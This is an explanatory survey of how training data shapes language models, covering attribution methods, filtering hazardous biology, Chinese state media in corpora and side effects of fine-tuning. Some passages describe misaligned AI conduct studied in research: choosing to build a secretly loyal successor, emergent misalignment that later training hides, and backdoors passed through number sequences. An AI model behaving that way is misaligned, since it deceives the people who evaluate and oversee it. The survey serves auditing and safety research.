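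OpenAI's GPT-4o gave these scores. Liu and colleagues had compared its scores with a human expert's on an earlier version of the tool and found that they mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.73, although the expert's were slightly higher. Both sets of scores measured only whether a document was about the right subject, not whether it had affected the answer.

### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of an answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true. One reason is that short matches are very common. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues compared documents written by people with the Pile, after removing documents from the Pile that overlapped heavily with them. At a typical point in these new documents, the preceding six tokens also appeared in the same order in the Pile. The writers had not learned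 to write from the Pile, and a model's answer will also contain many matches of this length, whatever caused it.

A longer match is better evidence that the model has memorised a passage, but the passage may have little to do with the part of the answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo's answers to moral questions in several languages. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, an auditor who wanted to know why the model judged an action wrong would mostly have found sources for the phrases around the decision.

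Text can also influence a model without leaving any match, most simply when the model paraphrases it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone had renamed its variables. It did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a method designed for the task, because every new name interrupted the match and left only short stretches that many documents shared. Translation removes even those stretches, so an argument that a model learned from a Chinese newspaper article and repeats in English may have no words in common with the article.

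Models also learn things that their training text does not contain. In a 2024 experiment, Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a training corpus. Models trained on the rest still learned to accept it, apparently from related constructions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar effect with facts. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that each link two names, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Each pair of names occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. The model knew roughly 660 of the facts. They then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, along with many that contained only one, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model failed on only 261 of the facts that the first had known. It may have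 guessed some of the others from what is usually true of similar places or people, and the filter may have missed sentences that used an unexpected form of a name.

Some influences belong to the corpus as a whole. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often words occur in a corpus with how often they occur in a test. They used the measure

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

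where Q(w) is the frequency of a word w in the test, P(w) is its frequency in the corpus, and the sum runs over all the words in the test. The value is low when the corpus often uses the words that the test often uses. To see whether this affected results, they selected documents from one corpus to lower the value by different amounts, and trained new models on the same number of tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the chosen tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit by which the value fell, while accuracy on other tests showed no such trend. No single document accounts for this effect, so no search for matching passages could find it.

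### Leaving an example out

Data attribution tries to estimate causes directly. It asks what the model would have done if a certain example had been missing from its training data. If D is the corpus, z is one example in it, A is the training procedure that turns a corpus into a model, and φ is some measurement of the model, then the effect of leaving out z is

φ(A(D without z)) − φ(A(D))

A training document's influence on an answer is usually measured using the model's error on that answer, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. If the error rises when the document is missing from the training data, the document helped to produce the answer. The most direct way to test this is to retrain the model without the document, but testing every document in a corpus of three billion would mean training three billion models.

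Influence functions offer a shortcut. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In the version that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the influence of a training example z on an answer z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

Here θ\* stands for the finished model's weights, and L(θ\*, z) for its error on z. The gradient ∇L(θ\*, z) lists how fast the error on z would rise as each weight increased, and the other gradient is the same list for the answer. The Hessian, H, is a table of how these gradients change as the weights change, averaged over the corpus. Multiplying the gradient for z by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates, up to scale, how the weights would change if z had been left out. The ᵀ means that these changes are multiplied item by item with the answer's gradient and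 added up to give a single score. That score, divided by the number of training examples, is the estimated rise in the error on the answer if z had been left out.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, chosen to minimise half the squared error on 101 measurements. That weight is the average of the measurements. If the average is 5 and one measurement is 15, the gradient for that measurement is 5 − 15 = −10, and H is 1. The formula predicts that leaving out the measurement would change the average by −10/101, or about −0.099. The true change is −0.100.

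Language models are too large for this calculation. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients of one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to a sixteenth of their size, but the table for that layer would still have needed more than 80 gigabytes. Researchers therefore treat each layer separately, compress the gradients and replace H with something easier to calculate. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used such approximations on models with up to 52 billion weights.

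Some difficulties would remain even with a faster computer. The formula assumes that training has brought the error to a true minimum, but developers usually stop before that. The usual mathematical corrections change what the score means. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the score for a neural network measures how the model responds when a sentence receives extra weight, and does not directly predict the result of retraining without that sentence. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a related theoretical quantity and did not retrain their largest models.

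Two training runs on the same corpus can also produce different models by chance, if the documents come in a different order or the weights start from different random values. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that no attribution method can trace these differences to the data. They therefore keep the order and starting weights fixed, and ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

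### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers can test an attribution method on a model small enough to retrain many times. Each time, they remove a random part of the training data, use the method to predict how the model's error will change, and retrain the model to measure the actual change. They report the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, which is 1 if the method ranks all the retrained models correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

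*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times. The figures are averages over 50 test passages.

| Method | How it estimates the effect of an example | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
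| EK-FAC | Uses the finished model and an approximate Hessian for each layer | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses the finished model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is much more accurate because it calculates how each example affected the actual sequence of updates that produced the model. In their original tests, Ilyas and Engstrom also applied it to Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. When they removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained the model, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results, while the two older methods they tested did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20%, because the method assumes that the effects of small changes add up.

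Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that achieving this accuracy for one answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes ways to share the computation among many answers, but the largest language model it tests has only 92 million weights. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and some standard procedures do not. It needs states saved during training as well, but Quirke and colleagues note that developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights. Outsiders can therefore use MAGIC on their own fine-tuning of these models, but not on the original pretraining.

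Methods that use only the finished model need less computation and can handle larger models. Li and colleagues built an index of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, the largest of the Swiss Apertus models, and could then trace 1,000 answers in under four minutes. Repeatedly retraining a model of that size would have taken too much computation, so they trained it for one more step on the examples that their method ranked highest and checked whether its original answer became more probable. The improvement was up to 2.2 times as large as with an earlier method. This test measures the effect of seeing an example again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. On a small task where they did retrain GPT-2 without single examples, the correlation between the method's estimates and the measured effects was only about 0.40. They have not tested the method on a full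 pretraining corpus.

A modest correlation can still be useful for finding a group of influential texts. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on material that included biology relevant to weapons, and used MAGIC to score every token for its contribution to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. When they removed the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained the model, its error on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

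### Where attribution fails

Facts that occur in many documents are especially hard to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up computer function. The model could have learned these facts only from documents the researchers had written, so they knew which documents a tracing method should find. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact occurred in one document, but fewer than 10% when each occurred in 50 differently worded documents. For another method, EK-FAC, the share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding decoy documents that imitated the test question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

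Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how these methods score a document. The methods average over the whole text, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual measure of error also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token a probability p, the token's gradient is 1 − p times as large as it would be under an alternative measure, the negative log-odds. A token with a probability of 99% therefore counts for only a hundredth as much, even if it states the fact. Switching to the negative log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. These tests covered fine-tuning on invented facts, and it is unclear how much these changes would help with a pretraining corpus.

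Repetition also causes a problem that more accurate scoring of single documents cannot solve. If 50 documents state the same fact, the model will probably still be able to state it after any one of them is removed. Each document may then correctly receive a score near zero, although the model could not state the fact if all 50 were removed. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that adding up scores for single examples ignores interactions between them. With corpora as repetitive as those that Elazar and colleagues surveyed, an auditor often needs to assess the effect of all the copies and paraphrases together.

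Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right kind of text in a pretraining corpus. For facts and grammatical patterns that a model learned only when certain sentences were in its corpus, they checked what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those sentences. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, in sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for words such as "himself" and "herself" and at most 35% for facts. Among the highest-ranked sentences for facts from Wikipedia, 66% contained only one of the two names in the fact, for example Paris without France, and 19% contained both.

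Some of these apparent errors may be real influences. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", and a model trained on many mentions of Paris may become more likely to give it as an answer. Nobody can tell which sentences influenced the model without retraining it on a corpus that lacks them.

Simple word matching is often better at finding a document that states a fact. BM25, a word-matching method, did well throughout the tests by Yu and colleagues because the invented functions had unique names. Its advantage can disappear when researchers measure how documents affect the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained a model from scratch without the texts that various methods had ranked highest. The model's error rose more without the texts chosen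 by the paper's own gradient-based method than without those chosen by BM25, although this comparison covered only four test passages. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in training data, for instance by changing Italy to Canada. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retrained the model. It repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had. No single method did best on all the tasks in their benchmark.

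### Presence, resemblance and cause

An auditor can therefore make three different claims about a text, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This text was present | An exact search of the full corpus | The developer may have trained the model on a different corpus |
| This text resembles the answer | OLMoTrace, or a ranking by shared words | The model might have given the same answer without it |
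| Removing this text would change the answer | Retraining without the text, or an estimate from a method that has predicted retraining accurately in similar conditions | Other copies may replace it, or the result may depend on chance in training |

Suppose the letter-sorting company tries a fully open model and finds that it, too, praises a Chinese government policy. An exact search might find 3,000 articles about the policy from a state newspaper, and OLMoTrace might find a distinctive phrase that the answer shares with one of them. The company could then say that the articles were in the corpus and that the answer resembles one of them. If an influence function also ranked the articles highly, the company would have good reason to choose them for a retraining experiment. With correlations as low as those of the methods that need less computation, the ranking would not be enough to conclude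 that the articles caused the praise.

The company could not take the first step with the open-weight Chinese model it first considered, because it does not have the model's training corpus to search. It could trace the effects of any examples it used to fine-tune the model, and MAGIC might do this very accurately. But if the model already praised the policy when the company downloaded it, those examples could not be the cause.

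## Experiments that change the training data

Retraining a model without a particular text gives the strongest evidence that the text affects the model's behaviour. If the two training runs are otherwise identical, the text must be responsible for any difference between the models that is too large to be chance. Researchers also use this test to check attribution methods.

To keep everything else equal, researchers who remove text from a corpus have to add other text or repeat some of what remains, so that the corpus stays the same size. If they are studying a finished assistant, they also have to give both models the same post-training. Ideally they would train each version several times to allow for chance, but pretraining is so expensive that they often train each only once.

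### Removing hazardous biology

Post-training can teach a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving the relevant biology out of a model's training data would make the model harder to misuse.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered corpus. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in its final stage. In a less strict version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones,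 which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The researchers repeated a small part of the remaining text when training the filtered models, to keep the amount of training equal.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers gave 46% correct, against 25% for guessing. So they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

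O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the post-training safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The researchers did not turn any of their models into assistants, so the Wikipedia test is the closest they came to testing whether the effect survives post-training.

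The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, so a model with access to a search engine could make up for much of what it had not learned. The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the corpus, expecting it to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false documents still made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

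Filtering seems to work less well on attitudes than on facts. Other researchers had removed toxic text from a corpus and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, removing a few newspapers would probably change a model's opinion of a government less than removing a few thousand papers changes its knowledge of virology.

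### Adding text about AI systems

Web corpora contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave this way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

Tice and colleagues trained four models, also with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. They tested the models with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. One example of a misaligned action is building a successor model that is secretly loyal to the current one. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. The remaining 1,503 had no such documents,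 so the researchers could see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Change to the corpus | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added (about 1%) | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added (about 1%) | 9% | 6% |

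Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI system that considers the wrong action and decides against it, while the filtered model had hardly read about such situations. The increase from 45% to 51% is less convincing. It disappeared on the other questions, and the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results varied by chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours of advanced processor time.

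All four models then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the unchanged corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them narrowed from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 after it.

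The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on the unchanged corpus. An auditor who found those documents and predicted a more misaligned model would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly.

A reader asked in an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* whether the order of the data could explain the results better than its content, and proposed giving an ordinary model the same documents after pretraining. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test. Just before post-training, they gave the model trained on the unchanged corpus 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a tenth of what another model had read throughout pretraining. After identical post-training, the two models' rates of misaligned choices differed by only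 two percentage points, so the content of the documents seems to matter more than when the model reads them.

### What post-training leaves in place

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short comments to about 10% of the documents in a corpus and found that the timing of their use in training mattered a great deal. In each comment, written by Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, using a written set of principles. One model with three billion weights was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the last stage. Both were then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations.

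The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them late. In smaller models with less pretraining, the gap was only about four points. But against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, late comments worked at least as well as early ones. The effect of timing can therefore differ greatly between tests, which may be why the two teams disagree about it.

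Minder and colleagues wrote the answers in the example conversations to express the same character as the comments. When they used ordinary answers to the same questions instead, the benefits of the altered pretraining shrank.

Other experiments confirm that the result depends on the post-training that follows. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic text late in its training. Further training on helpful answers weakened this compassion, while further training on computer code preserved it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed only in the last part of their pretraining and then had the same post-training. The models differed reliably in how readily they learned to refuse requests, but differences in flattery and values changed direction when the researchers scored the same tests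 differently.

Post-training may bring in traces of a second pretraining corpus through the reward model, which scores answers so that the assistant can learn to produce better ones. Developers often use a reward model, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found persistent differences in values between reward models built from Llama and those built from Google's Gemma. Training them on enough human preferences could narrow these differences.

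*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. The experiments here are consistent with that finding, but they can't be used to predict how much of an effect will remain. So for the letter-sorting company, a change in the pretraining corpus could well affect the finished model, but the size and even the direction of the effect would be hard to guess from the documents alone.

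### Chinese state media in a public corpus

These experiments used text that researchers had written or selected for the purpose. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether text that a government spreads for its own reasons has already affected commercial models. Their six studies are the fullest attempt so far to connect particular training data with a model's political answers. The researchers state that no single study is decisive, but that state influence best explains all six together.

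Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to earlier research, followed scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they compared both collections with the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public corpus made from web crawls.

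They broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how much two documents, a and b, had in common:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times sequence i occurs in each document. If each document contains 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

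About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for those about meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Among the web datasets that make up CulturaX, the share was highest in mC4, at 2.1%, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website.

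Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. But that compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single address. When they made a fairer comparison by applying the same matching method to Wikipedia's articles, the ratio fell to about 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest came from other sites, including commercial ones, and most shared only some passages with a state article. Much of the overlap is probably official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet. A list of the largest web domains, like the one the European Union now requires, would therefore not reveal most of this text, and a filter that blocked state newspapers by address would not remove most of it.

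### Looking for the text in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the same text. Waight and colleagues selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated articles. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the original endings. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters had to change for the continuation to match the original ending.

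The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A limit of 20% roughly halved the rates for state phrases. Some models also continued longer passages. Given the first half of a report on Xi Jinping's New Year address for 2018, Claude 3 Opus produced text close enough to the second half to count as memorised.

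A model might complete an official slogan simply because it can end in only one way. To check this, the researchers collected the endings that followed each ten-word opening in a sample of Chinese web text, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of occurrences with ending i. Entropy is zero if the ending is always the same and rises as the endings become more varied. The median was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the comparison phrases, many of which were standard notices about copyright. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes it more likely that the models had seen them in training.

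These two studies are good evidence that leading American models were trained on text that the Chinese state had written or approved. They do not estimate how much of this text was in the training data, or show that it changed any of the models' answers.

### Adding state media to Llama 2

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues could not alter the training of a commercial model, and training many models from scratch would have cost too much. Instead they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had read very little Chinese. They made three versions, each from 64,000 extra Chinese examples:

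- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, on similar topics and from the same years
- general web documents from CulturaX, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

Each version then learned to answer questions by training on the same set of about 6,700 examples, nearly all in English. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would judge the answer more favourable about half the time.

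After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. At 512 tokens each, those articles contained at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web documents both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted news also answered no, and called China's socialist system a form of democracy. The scripted articles had the largest effect in Chinese. The effect carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese, and was weaker in other languages.

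The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative part of the design, because both sets of articles came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. The scripted articles had a larger effect, which suggests that their wording or slant mattered, and not only that they were Chinese news. However, the matching used broad topics, so the two sets may still have covered different events.

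It is less clear how well this represents a commercial model's training. In CulturaX, state-coordinated text is mixed with about 60 times as much other Chinese text. The experiment trained Llama 2 on the scripted articles without mixing in other text, and did so last, when new text tends to have the most influence. Tice and colleagues also found that text about AI had a larger effect, measured before post-training, when they added it late. The post-training here was brief and had no political purpose, so it shows little about how much of the effect would survive a commercial model's far longer post-training. Waight and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences and describe the result as a plausible mechanism. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, and with the example answers translated into Chinese.

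### Comparing languages and countries

The fourth study tested whether GPT-3.5, a commercial model, is more favourable to the Chinese government when it answers in Chinese than in English. It should be if Chinese state text has shaped it and it draws more on Chinese text when answering in Chinese. The researchers asked it the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable to China. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

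A larger test used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. The answer originally written in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger difference. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Answers about Russia and North Korea were often more favourable in Chinese, as one might expect if the models had learned from Chinese state media, which covers those governments more favourably than the Western press does.

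The fifth study used questions from real users, because researchers can write questions that ordinary people would never ask. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. However, in a sample of the Chinese conversations in WildChat, Waight and colleagues estimated that only 1.7% began with a request about Chinese politics, and almost half of those requests were for help writing something, such as an essay or a work document.

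The sixth study looked beyond China, covering 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Sweden. The researchers asked four models a total of 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models answered about equally favourably in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

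Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues report replicating the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication.

### Rival explanations

Every one of the six results could have another cause, and the studies partly cover for each other's weaknesses.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The matching documents share only common expressions | Study 1: human readers judged most pairs to involve copying | Some official wording spreads without anyone copying a whole article |
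| The models guessed the phrases | Study 2: the phrases had many possible endings | How much state text the models read |
| Any Chinese text makes a model kinder to China | Study 3: scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese text | Other Chinese text had some effect as well |
| Answers in Chinese are more positive about everything | Study 4: no difference on questions about other subjects | Whether companies train models differently for each language |
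| Only artificial questions produce the difference | Study 5: real users' questions produced it too | How often users meet it |
| The result is peculiar to China | Study 6: a similar pattern across 37 countries | Countries with a free press differ from others in many ways |

The third row matters most for the paper's conclusion. People who write in Chinese on the open web may take a more favourable view of their government than people who write about it in English. In the third study, even web documents without recognisable state text made the model's answers more favourable to the government. Some of the gap between Chinese and English answers in commercial models may therefore come from ordinary Chinese writing, and the six studies don't separate that share from the share due to state text. The researchers would reply that state control also shapes ordinary writing in China, since censors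 remove criticism before any crawler can collect it. That may well be true, but it would be a different cause, and a search of the corpus could not detect it because the censored text is missing.

Post-training is another possible source of the gap. If a company trained its model's political answers mainly in English, the model might be more critical or more careful in English than in other languages. That alone would not explain why the gap grows as press freedom falls, unless companies also do more post-training in the languages of freer countries. A model might also infer from a Chinese prompt that the user is Chinese and give answers that user would like. The sixth study is evidence against a simple version of this idea, because a model that flattered every nationality would favour Sweden in Swedish as much as Vietnam in Vietnamese.

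The researchers also checked whether a general property of the languages could explain the link between press freedom and answers about a user's own country. When they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, they mostly found no link with press freedom, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China. The link for a user's own country is still only a correlation.

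A larger gap is that no study has tested every step of the argument on the same model. The first study examined a public corpus that the commercial models may or may not have used. The second, fourth and fifth tested closed models whose training outsiders could not change. The third changed the training of a smaller, open-weight model, and the researchers do not know how closely their method resembles the training of commercial ones. To test the steps together, researchers would have to train two versions of a model from scratch, one with the 3.1 million matching documents and one without, then give both the same post-training and ask both the same questions in Chinese and English. O'Brien and colleagues did the pretraining part of such an experiment for biology, with a corpus of comparable difficulty to filter. It is well established that American models have learned from Chinese state text,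 and likely that this contributes to their more favourable answers in Chinese, but the size of the contribution will remain unknown until someone runs the full experiment for state media.

### Where an American model's data come from

The second study shows that if the letter-sorting company chose an American model to avoid Chinese political influence, that model could still have been trained on Chinese state text. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American companies, could reproduce such text. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, chose Llama 2 for their experiment because it had probably been trained on little or no state-coordinated Chinese text. The letter-sorting company would need evidence about the training data to tell these models apart, since their publishers are all American.

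A model's publisher may still affect its answers. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of their questions. The comparison does not show whether DeepSeek's corpus, its post-training or both caused the difference.

State media from countries other than China also reach these corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles and used them to identify state media in pretraining data across 136 countries and 114 languages. A company would have trouble finding a model trained on the open web without any government's text.

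Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintended. The Chinese state wrote its scripts to persuade readers, and developers collected them along with other text. Now that the effect is known, a government might publish text to influence future models, which would be a form of data poisoning. The six studies contain no evidence that any government has done this.

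A government could gain influence over language models without planning to. State media often publish free online because they do not depend on subscribers. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and *The New York Times* has sued to keep AI companies from using its work. As more independent publishers withdraw their text, state media will make up a larger share of the news that developers can collect freely, even if their output doesn't grow.

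## What auditors miss when they read training data

Few auditors can afford to retrain a model to test how a text affects it, so they read the data and judge its likely effect. Suppose the letter-sorting company chooses a fully open model, and its staff read the example answers from post-training. They would probably look for political slant, abuse and advice on deceiving people. Since 2025, researchers have found datasets that contain none of these but still change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They call such changes side effects.

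### Code, bird names and numbers

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. A program that scans code for security flaws would flag the insecure code with or without the educational framing, although only the code without it changed the models' general behaviour.

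Training on insecure code can also make larger models less aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four models, one with 397 billion weights, and all four gave less aligned answers after this training. Further training can hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave them to two of the eight test questions when its instructions resembled those of a coding task. An auditor who saw the 10,000 good examples might reasonably conclude that they had fixed the model.

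Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete American names from a book of 1838. The model began to answer other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker effect in open-weight models using the same names. A careful reader of the training data might notice that the names were old, but would still have to guess that the model would behave as if it lived in that period.

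Number sequences give a reader even fewer clues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that numbers can also pass on more complex traits, including a backdoor that made the student answer in French after a female name.

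Part of the signal hidden in the teacher's numbers can be measured. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced those numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher began with each number. In small Pythia models, these draws retained 40% to 92% of the effect. A statistician could therefore detect some of the signal by comparing the teacher's numbers with ones it wrote without the instruction, but auditors rarely have that second set.

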